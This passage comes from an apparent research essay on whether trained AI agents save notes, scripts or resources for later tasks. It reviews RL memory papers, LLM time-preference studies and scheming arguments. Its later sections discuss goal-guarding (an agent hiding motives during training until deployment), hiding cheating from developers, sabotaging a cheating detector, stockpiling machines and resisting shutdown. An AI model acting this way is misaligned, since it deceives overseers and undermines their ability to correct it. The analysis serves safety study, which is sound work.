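LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt in two of the three tasks, but better within three attempts in all of them. We'd expect this from an agent that gives up some immediate success to learn something useful. Less practice at first attempts could also explain the weaker start, because each LaMer update used 8 first attempts per task and ordinary training used 24. LaMer's attempts were more varied, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

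Jiang and colleagues found that raising the cross-attempt discount, which gives later attempts more weight, didn't always help. A value of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper.

They also trained the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt, so the agent did get credit for writing ones that helped later. Agents that could read only their reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 69.5% for agents that could read only the full record of earlier attempts and 74.4% for agents that could read both.

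Every attempt restarts from the same initial state, with the boxes back in their places and the agent's full allowance of moves restored. Only information carries over, so the agent can learn to leave itself a better plan but not to save moves for later attempts.

### Rewarding improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, also train over three attempts but reward each one for improving on the last. If attempt $n$ earns $R_n$, its training reward is

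$$D_n = R_n - R_{n-1}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

Added together, the three improvements equal $R_3$, which fits the paper's stated aim of maximizing the final attempt's reward. But the printed formula for an action's return doesn't simply add them. It adds the full returns of all later attempts, and the second attempt's return already includes the third's. Leaving out discounts within attempts and writing $\gamma$ for the discount between them, the first action's return is

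$$D_1 + \gamma(D_2 + \gamma D_3) + \gamma^2 D_3 = D_1 + \gamma D_2 + 2\gamma^2 D_3$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this equals $2R_3 - R_2$. The table shows how much each attempt's reward would count toward the first action under this formula, under a version that counts each improvement once, and under LaMer.

| Return for the first action | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE as printed, no discount | 0 | −1 | 2 |
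| MAGE as printed, discount 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Each improvement counted once, no discount | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each improvement counted once, discount 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| LaMer, discount 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Without a discount, the printed formula would give actions in the first attempt no credit for immediate success and would penalize them for leading to success in the second. An agent could then earn more by holding back early and doing well at the end. The double counting may be only a notation error, since LaMer's similar formula adds just the rewards within each later attempt. With the discount of 0.6 that Yang and colleagues used, early success still counts and the penalty for success in the second attempt is small.

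The MAGE paper reports a "slow-start, high-finish" pattern in Sokoban, where success rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. The measure counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so it can't fall. An agent that solved 40.6% of boards on each attempt, independently and without learning, would reach 79% within three attempts. Real boards differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure, but the rise alone isn't evidence that the agent held back or learned. The comparison with other methods is more informative. MAGE solved all the Webshop tasks, against 79.7% for GiGPO and 70.3% for LaMer.

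### Notes for different tasks

An agent that retries one puzzle can write down the answer to that puzzle. To help with a user's next request, its notes have to be useful for a different task. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, trained Qwen3-4B on sequences of three related but distinct tasks. Between tasks the agent rewrites a document of skills, which is the only thing that carries over. The training rule credits the two kinds of work separately:

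$$G_i^{\text{solve}} = R_i, \qquad G_i^{\text{write}} = \sum_{j=i+1}^{3} \gamma^{\,j-i} R_j$$

Here $\gamma$ is again 0.6. The decision to write a lesson receives credit from later tasks, while actions taken to solve a task receive credit only from that task. SkillRise solved 84.4% of Webshop tasks on the first try, compared with 77.3% for GiGPO. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, it solved 54.6% of tasks, compared with 46.1% for GiGPO. In a third environment, the success rate rose from 83.6% to 87.5% when the sequences grew from two tasks to six, which suggests that the document became more useful as the agent revised it.

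In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) train an agent to solve tasks and write notes, and they credit rewards from later tasks to both. In one of their games, the agent crosses a frozen lake using four buttons, A to D, without knowing which direction each button moves it. The directions stay the same for four tasks in a row, so a good note records what each button does. During training, the success rate rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth.

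The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, did somewhat better on the fourth task than on the first, so training improved an ability it already partly had. In a navigation game, however, a larger untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored highest on the first task and did worse once its prompt included its own notes and a partly revealed map.

Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of training could turn into ordinary single-task training if the agent can earn full reward on every task from scratch. In that case, using notes can't increase its reward. Developers who want an agent to learn to save information therefore need tasks that are hard to solve without that information.

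### Crediting a single write

Over a long series of sessions, it becomes hard to tell which saved memory helped. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) train a model to insert, update and delete memories during conversations of up to 32 sessions. After the last session, another model answers questions using the final memory. Each session's memory changes receive credit for the questions whose evidence came from that session, so saving a useful fact receives no credit if a later change removes it.

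GRPO has trouble with this setup because the attempts soon hold different memories. By the tenth session, one attempt may do well only because it has better notes from earlier sessions. Yan and colleagues therefore take the memory from one attempt just before a chosen session, rerun that session several times from it, and compare the results. They use these comparisons alongside the credit from the final memory.

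On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, Memory-R2 scored 50.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 43.1 for an earlier method, Memory-R1. In a separate comparison, replacing the combined method with ordinary GRPO lowered the score from 49.7 to 46.6. When training started with 32 sessions instead of building up from 8, it became unstable and the score fell to 24.1.

Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, compare the notes before and after each rewrite. Let $F_{t,j}$ be how well a fixed model does on target $j$ with the notes as they stand after rewrite $t$. The gain from that rewrite is

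$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \big(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\big)$$

For example, suppose the old notes would score 0.6 on the current target and 0.5 on the next, and the new notes would score 0.6 and 0.7. The new notes would score 1.3 in total, but the rewrite's gain is only 0.2, the difference from the old notes' total of 1.1. The return for a rewrite is its own gain plus the gains from all later rewrites.

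Subtracting what the old notes would have scored makes the updates less noisy. In a test with an untrained writer, their variance fell by about 25%. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because the value of the old notes cancels just as lucky starts do.

Tang and colleagues trained their writer to keep notes while reading scientific papers in pieces. Its notes shrank from 202 tokens to 43 on average, while the score for identifying the papers' main methods, tasks and datasets rose from 37.8 to 51.3. When they credited rewrites with the resulting scores but didn't subtract the old notes' value, the trained writer did not consistently beat using no notes. Because the pieces belong to one document, the experiment shows how to credit a write with later benefits but not whether the method works across separate user requests.

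Developers can also reward a model without waiting for later tasks. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to rewrite an agent's instructions and bases the reward on how well the agent does when it repeats the previous batch of tasks with the new instructions. This encourages lessons that would have helped with past tasks. Those lessons will probably help with similar tasks later, but no later task affects the update.

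### Information and material resources

These experiments show that training can teach a model to write things down because they help later. They are weaker evidence about saving credits or machines, because saving those leaves fewer for the current task. Writing a note takes some effort, but the agent can read it repeatedly without using it up.

None of the experiments let the agent carry over unspent moves, credits or compute. Tang and colleagues limited the notes to 256 tokens, but each rewrite replaced all the text, so leaving space empty had no later benefit. The shorter notes came from better selection, not from saving space for later. *Memory-R2* penalizes the agent for keeping too much text, which encourages frugality.

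We can work out what the same training rules would reward if three tasks shared a budget. We use the earlier example, with 12 credits and a reward of $10\sqrt{x}$ for spending $x$ credits on a task. For LaMer and MAGE, we treat the three attempts as three such tasks and ignore discounts within each attempt.

| Training rule | Best amount to spend on the first task |
|---|---|
| SkillRise | 12 |
| LaMer, discount 0.6 | 8.1 |
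| *Connect the Dots* | 4 |
| Final reward only, MAGE's stated aim | 0 |

SkillRise would teach the agent to write excellent notes but also to spend every credit, because the agent spends credits while solving a task, and only that task's reward counts toward those actions. If only the final task's reward counted, the agent would save everything for that task and earn 34.6, while an even split would earn 60.0. An agent's skill at saving information therefore doesn't show how it would treat a budget. That depends on which later rewards count toward its spending decisions during training.

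An agent that learns to save information might still generalize to saving limited resources. After training on the frozen lake, Chen and colleagues' model also improved in a game about discovering recipes, but both games reward learning facts about the environment. The closest test with a limited resource is AllocBench, where a model that learned to save tool slots in a ball game didn't save them in numeric problems. Nobody in these studies trained an agent only to save information and then checked whether it left credits unspent.

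Training an agent to keep notes could make it more practical for the agent to save material resources, even if the training gives it no motive to do so. An agent that has learned to record useful facts about its environment may well record the name and login of a machine it reserved. If it had some other reason to reserve the machine on Monday, a later session could read the note and use the machine.

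## Habits of saving learned from human text

Human writing could give an agent a reason to save other than reward. Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict a large amount of text, most of it written by people. People keep emergency funds, back up their files and write scripts that a colleague might need next month. To predict their text well, a model has to be able to continue it as a careful person would. If the finished agent also behaves like that person, it may save things that no reward taught it to save.

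The last step of this argument is the uncertain one, because a model that knows saving is wise may not advise others to save, and a model that gives this advice may not save for its own later tasks. The coding agent could explain why a team should hold some credits in reserve, recommend that its user do so, and then spend all 60 of its remaining credits on the export. To keep some back, it would also have to treat the advice as applying to its own credits.

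People also write about spending on impulse, and much advice about saving exists because people don't save enough. A model could therefore learn impatience from pretraining as easily as thrift.

### Early models looked impatient

The first measurements pointed toward impatience. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked whether models pick up human economic biases from their training text. They offered nine models a choice between $1,000 at some point from one month to 50 years away and a smaller sum now. Each model answered 217 versions of the question 100 times. They then fitted a standard formula for how people value delayed money:

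$$U(x,d) = \frac{x}{1+kd}$$

Here $x$ is the amount, $d$ is the delay, and a larger $k$ means that value falls faster with time.

Six of the nine models failed a basic competence test. Four sometimes preferred $0 now to money later, and the other two valued money inconsistently as the delay grew. The three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted the future more steeply than the people in an earlier experiment. The discounting formula fitted the two GPT models closely but Gemini poorly, so the finding rests mainly on two models now several generations old.

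### Newer models choosing for a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The prompt told the model to choose "for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A model with a rate of 5%, for example, would choose to wait a year once the later sum passed about $105.

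The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 were at or below 7.5%. Newer models tended to choose more consistently. When the researchers told models which rate the user wanted, all 15 models in this second test applied it correctly at least 94% of the time.

These models don't look impatient, but the result may be weak evidence of thrift. A user who takes $100 today can put it in a savings account, so a sensible adviser would compare the later offer with $100 plus interest. Most of the rates are close to ordinary returns on savings and investments. A model could produce them from some knowledge of finance, without any general tendency to favor the future.

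### Choices that depend on the role, or make no sense

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the role a model was told to play. They gave 12 models a list of choices between sooner and later payments of around 20 cents and asked where on the list the model would switch to the later payment. The answers correspond to discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, with higher numbers meaning more patience.

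Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close to the expected shift across most of that range when told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction from the instructions. Some of the others gave the same answer every time or answered almost at random. The two responsive models became more patient in the role of finance minister and less patient in a national disaster scenario.

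The models also chose later rewards when told to act as an AI agent or assistant. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that models able to reason about time come to see themselves as future-oriented. Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a model's own preferences. However, the models were told to play a role, and they could have been imitating the many patient, calculating machines in human writing. They also had nothing to gain or lose, since the money was imaginary.

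Some models don't have a coherent time preference to measure. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families on payments of up to $85 with delays of up to six months. They modeled the chance of choosing the later payment as

$$P_{\text{later}} = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\,d + b_p\,r)$$

where $d$ is the delay, $r$ is the percentage premium for waiting, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. In orderly discounting, a longer delay makes waiting less attractive ($b_d < 0$) and a larger premium makes it more attractive ($b_p > 0$). Most of the models didn't show this pattern. Qwen3-4B even needed a smaller premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, and its trade-off between delay and premium still changed when the researchers switched its reasoning on or off.

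Tak and colleagues also tested for the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give up an object they own than they would pay to get it. If models absorbed human attachment to possessions, they should show the same effect. The researchers asked for buying and selling prices for mugs, notebooks and other small items, and every model they tested showed the reverse. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17, while its average buying price was $7.89. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to name fair prices instead of selfish ones. If so, a common human habit can disappear or even reverse by the time a model reaches its users.

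### Advice to save

There is much stronger evidence that models advise people to save. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 950 US adults to write requests for help with spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who asked GPT-5.2 for advice every year from age 22 and followed it exactly. Each year's request was one the adults had written, with the simulated person's age, income and savings filled in. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts.

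Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, whereas in the survey over 20% of every age group had less than that. Terms for ready cash and emergency funds also appeared in 84% of the advice answers, although only 6% of the people asking had mentioned them.

To summarize the advice, the researchers looked for the preferences that would make it optimal in a standard economic model of saving over a lifetime. One of these preferences, the yearly discount factor, is normally a little below 1 but was 1.034 for GPT-5.2. Someone with that discount factor would give a year at age 65 nearly four times the weight of a year at 25. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra were similar, at 1.054 and 1.032.

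Choukhmane and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation, that the model sets high targets because people tend to fall short of them. Its recommendations suggest that it also relies on rules of thumb. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% or less of the person's savings, a limit that human advisers have popularized since the 1990s. The economic model almost never recommended withdrawing so little. The withdrawal pattern is the best sign in any of these studies that saving habits come from human text, because the 4% limit is a human convention that nothing in the simulated economy produces.

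The advice was also better for building a reserve than for using one. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model's advice was to cut spending by about as much, even though they had plenty of savings. The optimal plan was to draw on those savings and hardly cut spending at all.

An agent that treated its credits this way would be saving without planning, because its reserve would not depend on how much work lay ahead. In the earlier example, spending $x$ credits on a task earns $10\sqrt{x}$. Suppose the agent starts with 12 credits and always keeps 20% of what it has. If it knows that only one task is coming, it still leaves 2.4 credits unspent and earns 31.0 instead of 34.6. If 12 tasks are coming, it spends 9.6 credits on the first and earns about 56 in total, while an even split would earn 120.

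These habits depend partly on how people ask. The discount factor fell to 0.990 when the public's prompts were replaced with a structured one that listed the person's full finances and asked for professional life-cycle planning. The model also relied less on round numbers and let people spend more of their savings after losing a job. It seems to have knowledge of planning that it doesn't use when people ask casually.

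### Time preference inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for time preference in the internal activity of the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Several methods identified the same group of components in its middle and upper layers. Time spans from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters there. Around the point where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, a simple split between short-term and long-term options replaced this ordering.

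The researchers added a vector that pushed this activity toward the long-term side. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. If we read their score as the log-odds of a two-way choice, the chance of a long-term answer rose from about 54% to 80%. Pushing the other way made answers more short-term, and pushing too hard damaged the text. The researchers call this "suggestive evidence" that steering works, which seems fair because they tested one model and used mostly forced choices.

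The same model handled deadlines poorly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked it to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, given a deadline of one to five years. Only the first option could pay out in time, but the model picked the second about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only some of the leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model can measurably lean toward the future and still be unable to work out what will be available when it is needed, which an agent would have to do to save usefully.

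### Why the results conflict

On a standard questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. This result is far from that of *EconEvals*, although the two sound similar. We can compare them by calculating the payment in 180 days that would be worth as much as $100 today, assuming $k$ uses the questionnaire's usual unit of days.

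| Estimate | Payment in 180 days that matches $100 now |
|---|---|
| People in the questionnaire comparison | $334 |
| Models discounting 3 times less steeply | $178 |
| Models discounting 8 times less steeply | $129 |
| Least patient model in *EconEvals* | $106 |
| Most patient model in *EconEvals* | $102 |

The fitted curves imply that every model in *EconEvals* would wait six months for $110, and that none of the models in the questionnaire would.

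The studies differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to one cause. Ross and colleagues told older models that the money was theirs, while Fish and colleagues had newer models choose for somebody else, and the sums and delays also differed. Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and they show that the role matters for some models. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini changed their answers when their role changed. Ross and colleagues also found that GPT-4 treated losses differently when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one, but they didn't repeat this comparison for delays.

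Wording matters when it changes what the model is asked to do, as the structured request for financial advice did. Superficial changes seem to matter much less. Fish and colleagues tried 36 names for the user on six models, and nearly all the variation in results came from the choice of model.

Newer models aren't always more patient. On identical questions, the implied interest rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, but rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Developers change both the pretraining text and the later training between versions, so the differences don't show which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of human text, researchers would need to test the same model right after pretraining and again after its later training, and none of these studies does this.

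### From a user's money to an agent's credits

None of the six studies gives a model anything it could save for its own later tasks. They measure models' knowledge of saving and the recommendations they make, so readers have to infer how the models would act. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that even their own, simpler test assumes models would act in line with their answers.

There are good reasons to doubt that a model's answers about money predict how it will act as an agent. A question about money gives the model both options, while an agent working on a task would have to think of saving by itself. Money also keeps most of its value, and the user who owns it has a future to provide for. An agent's credits may expire, and the agent may not regard whatever handles a later request as itself. In AllocBench, where using a tool slot left fewer for later problems, leading models usually saved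 slots in the abstract ball game but hardly ever did when they had to write scripts.

Patience also turns out to matter very little over the periods in which agents work. Suppose the agent has 12 credits for two tasks a week apart, and it gives the second task's reward a weight of $\delta$ relative to the first. It should then spend

$$x = \frac{12}{1+\delta^2}$$

credits on the first task. With the interest rate of the most patient model in *EconEvals*, this comes to 6.00 credits, and with that of the least patient, 6.01. Even the people in the questionnaire comparison, who would want $334 in six months to give up $100 now, would spend only about 6.5. An agent that gave the second task no weight would spend all 12. Measurements of time preference can't tell us whether an agent counts the next task at all, and its spending depends almost entirely on that.

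The saving habits most likely to carry over to a coding agent may be ones these studies didn't test, such as keeping scripts, logs and backups. Programmers do this routinely, and a coding agent's work is much more like the programming in its training text than like retirement planning. So an agent may be more likely to save the diagnostic script than to hold back credits or reserve a second machine.

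## What happens to saving habits that the reward neither asks for nor forbids

Suppose the coding agent begins reinforcement learning with a programmer's habit of keeping useful scripts. If it trains only on isolated tasks and keeping a script doesn't lower its reward, the average update neither strengthens nor weakens the habit, as the earlier derivation showed. The habit can therefore survive training. The reason behind the habit also matters, because an agent that copies what programmers do may save different things from one that wants to be ready for later work. If both earn the same score, the reward doesn't favor either.

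### Goals that earn the same reward

In the earlier gold-coin example, from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), the goal of getting coins over ten minutes and the goal of getting them over all time can lead to the same reward. Training can separate two goals only in situations where they lead to different actions. For example, a model whose goal is gold objects in general does as well as one whose goal is gold coins until an episode includes a gold cupcake.

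The coding agent could similarly learn the goal "repair this export" or the broader goal "keep this company's exports running". If the trainer wipes the machine after every task, an agent with the broader goal can't do anything to help later exports, so it makes the same repair as an agent with the narrower one. In deployment, where files last, the agent with the broader goal would have a reason to save the diagnostic script.

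Carlsmith thinks goals may extend beyond the episode by default, because adding a time limit takes extra work. A model that gets five minutes for a math problem might still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. The model may also measure time in something other than minutes. If it learns to finish within 100 clicks, it's unclear how long that limit lasts when a user can leave for a week between clicks.

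But training penalizes a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the present reward. The math model would score badly if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. How much this protects against long-term goals depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far training allows the reward to fall below the maximum. We saw earlier that a penalty of 0.005 for copying a script could have little noticeable effect over a whole training run. A saving habit with such a small penalty could survive training.

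Carlsmith describes two ways a model could develop a goal that extends beyond the current episode. In one, the goal develops on its own and survives because it goes along with high reward. This can happen before the model knows that other episodes exist, when "coins" and "coins in this episode" would mean the same thing to it. It could also happen later, if a model with a confused mix of impulses reflects on its goals and settles on a long-term one.

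The other route requires a model that understands how its training works. Suppose it has a short-lived curiosity that sometimes distracts it from its task. Training could remove the curiosity, but it could also extend it into the distant future. The model would then have a reason to score well now, to keep its curiosity and satisfy it later. Gradient descent would have to make this change through small steps that each raise the reward, and Carlsmith doubts such a path exists in many cases. Tiny changes to a person's synapses probably wouldn't turn someone who wants to spend the evening with family into someone devoted to the far future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are often wrong.

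A habit of saving scripts fits the first route better because it exists before reinforcement learning starts and doesn't require the agent to know anything about training.

#### Longer episodes

The basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies as much to month-long training episodes as to five-minute ones. In the month-long case, which Carlsmith considers, training would directly penalize a model for ignoring consequences three weeks away, but still not for ignoring what happens a year later.

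Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes raise the probability somewhat. A model trained on them would have more practice at predicting distant consequences, and it could later use that skill to pursue a longer-term goal. Carlsmith's intuition is also that a model used to planning a month ahead is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future, but he admits he has trouble justifying this.

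Developers can also use short episodes to encourage long-term goals, by rewarding actions they expect to help later. Carlsmith warns that such predictions may not distinguish well between the goals that could motivate an action. A grader who rewards the coding agent for reserving a spare machine might be encouraging it to prepare for users' requests, or just to control more machines. If the machine sits idle until the episode ends, the grader has little evidence to tell these goals apart.

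### Counting the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a formal version of the idea that many goals fit the same training. They represent a goal as a list $\theta$ of how much reward each situation is worth. The training-compatible goal set contains every $\theta$ under which the agent's behavior in training was the best available:

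$$G_T = \{\theta : a(s) \in \arg\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s,a') \ \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}}\}$$

Here $S_{\text{train}}$ is the set of situations the agent visited in training, $a(s)$ is the action it takes in situation $s$, and $Q_\theta(s,a')$ is the total reward it could expect after action $a'$ if $\theta$ were the true reward. Situations outside $S_{\text{train}}$ can have very different values without affecting whether a goal belongs to the set.

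Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to prove a result about shutdown. They consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation that can shut down or carry on, where carrying on would let it reach $n$ situations that it could return to repeatedly. If a goal compatible with training favors shutting down, being shut down must be worth more under that goal than any of the $n$ situations, because the agent could collect their rewards repeatedly and still prefers to stop. Swapping the value of being shut down with the value of one of the $n$ situations gives a new goal that favors carrying on. The new goal still fits training, since neither situation occurred there.

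Each goal that favors shutdown therefore has $n$ counterparts that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals with a preference favor carrying on. With nine such situations, that is 90%.

We can make a similar calculation for saving. Suppose that giving up a spare machine leads to one final outcome, while keeping it lets the agent choose among four others. If we pick the agent's ranking of the five outcomes at random, the agent will prefer to keep the machine in four cases out of five.

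However, these assumptions are hard to accept in the case of a coding agent. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, but a language model starts with strong tendencies learned from human text. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any it saw in training, but a coding agent with a spare machine would soon be running tests and reading logs again, as it did in training.

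The proof's most important assumption for our question is that the agent values distant rewards enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single reward for shutting down. An agent that cared only about the present request would have no reason to keep a machine for later, whatever the machine made possible. The theorem describes what tends to follow from a long-term goal, but it doesn't show that training on single tasks produces one.

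*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) further limits predictions of this kind by proving that neither power nor any other widely useful goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. For example, the coding agent might have to choose between keeping 30 credits and keeping a second machine, where each allows things the other doesn't. The paper argues that such results predict more when agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, and an ordinary support job offers no such chance.

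### Keys the agent can't use

An agent can also learn to gather a resource for its own sake rather than to save it for later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a maze with keys and chests. A small neural network received the maze as an image and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key, and keys earned no reward by themselves.

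Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held.

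In the training mazes, an agent could do well by gathering every key it saw, because there was always another chest to open. It also picked up keys more often than it opened chests, which may have made gathering keys easier to learn. This habit reduced the agent's return only in the new mazes. If the agent spends 35 steps fetching keys it can't use before it opens the last chest, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the chest's value from 1 to 0.70. Training on such mazes would have discouraged the detour.

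*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same maze and describes the ambiguity similarly. An agent that values both keys and chests behaves much like one that values only chests in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but it takes long detours for keys in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

A few training examples that distinguish the intended goal from a habit can make a large difference. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it kept heading for the upper right corner unless the cheese's position in training had varied over quite a large area.

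#### How this differs from saving for later

The key collector isn't saving keys for later chests. Its episode ends after one maze, and its keys disappear. If it were saving, it should collect fewer keys when fewer chests lay ahead, but it kept collecting after it had more than enough for every chest in the maze.

A coding agent could pick up a similar habit if extra machines always helped in its training tasks. It might then reserve five machines for a job that needs one. If nobody reclaimed them, the next request would begin with four spare machines, and an auditor might suspect stockpiling. But the agent might not try to record their logins or keep them running, since it would value getting machines rather than having them later.

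These experiments don't show how likely this is in language-model agents. The 2025 work also used maze agents, which had to work out from rewards alone what keys were for. A language model already knows this from human text, and its instructions usually describe the task. Carlsmith notes that some concerns about learning the wrong goal apply differently to language-model agents, because they can so easily get information about the right one. That information should help an agent that acts on its understanding of a request, but it would help less with a strong habit of acquiring machines. Leading models in AllocBench similarly kept building scripts that they had good reason to postpone.

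### Agents that pursue reward itself

The goals so far concern coins, exports and keys, but a model might instead learn to pursue reward. Whether it would then save for later depends on which episodes it seeks reward for. An on-episode reward seeker seeks reward only for its current episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker also seeks it for other episodes, perhaps those of every running copy of the same model. Only a beyond-episode seeker would have a reason to leave a script for the copy that handles Thursday's request.

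Pretraining may favor the broader version, because people usually write about an AI model as a single entity with one name, even when thousands of copies are running. Developers also train models to keep a consistent character across conversations. A model that starts to pursue reward might therefore think of all its copies as itself.

There is weak experimental evidence for this. Researchers deliberately built a model that cheats for reward, then asked it to write a prompt for a cheating detector. It reasoned about how to weaken the detector subtly, even though nobody would use the detector in that episode. But a model built to cheat may not resemble one that ordinary training produces. Claude Opus 4.6 has also occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests a narrower sense of self.

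#### Isolated and interacting episodes

Training on isolated tasks does little to reduce this concern. If the trainer deletes everything between episodes, an agent that wants to help later copies has no way to do so, and it behaves like an agent that cares only about its own episode. Training may leave the motive in place because it never lowers the agent's reward.

Training can weaken the motive if episodes affect one another but the trainer scores them separately. Suppose several copies of an agent work on one codebase, and each earns reward only for its own part. If writing a tool for the others lowers a copy's own chance of success by 2 percentage points, it would learn to stop helping, even if the tool raises another copy's chance by 10 points.

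The same pressure can come from training a model to report honestly, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on an earlier task, as some developers do. A beyond-episode seeker might hide its method of cheating so that developers wouldn't fix the flaw and other copies could keep exploiting it. It would then get less reward for its report than an on-episode seeker, which would have no reason to hide the cheating.

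So isolated tasks might preserve a saving habit that training in a persistent environment would remove, unless the trainer adds the tasks' scores together.

#### Hiding the motive until deployment

A capable beyond-episode seeker could respond to this pressure by not saving during training. Carlsmith uses the term "goal-guarding" for performing well in training so that training doesn't change one's goals. The coding agent would write no tools for other copies while it thought training might penalize this, then start saving once it believed that risk was gone. Its behavior in training would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do with spare machines in deployment.

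This strategy requires the agent to understand its training, plan around it and avoid mistakes, such as deciding too early that training is over. The agent must also think about matters that don't help with the current task, which pressure to finish quickly discourages. Redwood Research adds that reasoning of the form "seek reward now because it serves my long-term goal" may weaken if training never requires it.

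Goal-guarding may be especially hard for reward seekers to maintain. Wanting reward for all copies and wanting it for this episode are so similar that a small update might turn one into the other. Chances to raise other copies' rewards also come up often during training. A model that wanted something unrelated to training, such as paperclips, would have fewer chances to reveal itself by pursuing its goal.

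A reward seeker already has much of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires, because it has to understand how its graders work. An on-episode reward seeker might also drift toward wanting reward for all copies of itself. Nothing would correct this change if it didn't reduce the reward.

Developers' choice of which models to deploy may also favor goal-guarding. A model that guards a longer-term goal tries to pass safety tests so that it will be deployed, while an on-episode seeker may take a tempting reward even if doing so gets it rejected. Suppose developers have 60 candidates that are on-episode seekers and 20 that are goal-guarders. If tests catch half of the seekers but only a tenth of the goal-guarders, 30 seekers and 18 goal-guarders remain, and the share of goal-guarders rises from 25% to 37.5%.

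#### How likely each type is

If a model deployed in the near future is one of the three types of reward seeker, one estimate from 2026, based on judgment rather than measurement, puts the chance that it is an on-episode seeker at 55%. The chance is 25% for a beyond-episode seeker that guards its goals and 20% for one that doesn't. On-episode seekers rank highest mainly because of the expectations that near-future models won't be good at goal-guarding, that their sense of self will be easy to change, and that training will include some interaction between episodes.

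If training tasks remain fully isolated, the last of these reasons disappears, and beyond-episode seekers that don't guard their goals become more plausible. The combined estimate for the two beyond-episode types is already 45%. Given these numbers, we shouldn't assume that a reward-seeking agent would ignore later tasks just because its training tasks were separate.

Redwood Research places reward seekers in a broader family of fitness-seekers, which pursue whatever causes training or developers to keep a pattern of behavior. A fitness-seeker could care only about the return on each action, or about remaining in use after deployment, rather than about the reward for a whole episode. We can work out whether each motive would lead an agent to save a script.

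| What the agent wants | When it would save the script for a later request |
|---|---|
| High return on the current action | When the later score counts toward that action |
| High reward on the current episode | When the later request is part of that episode |
| To remain in use | When useful leftovers make developers more likely to keep it |
| High reward for all copies | When another copy could find and use the script |

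An agent that wants to remain in use might save things people will notice, such as a well-documented script, and care less about a reserve that nobody sees.

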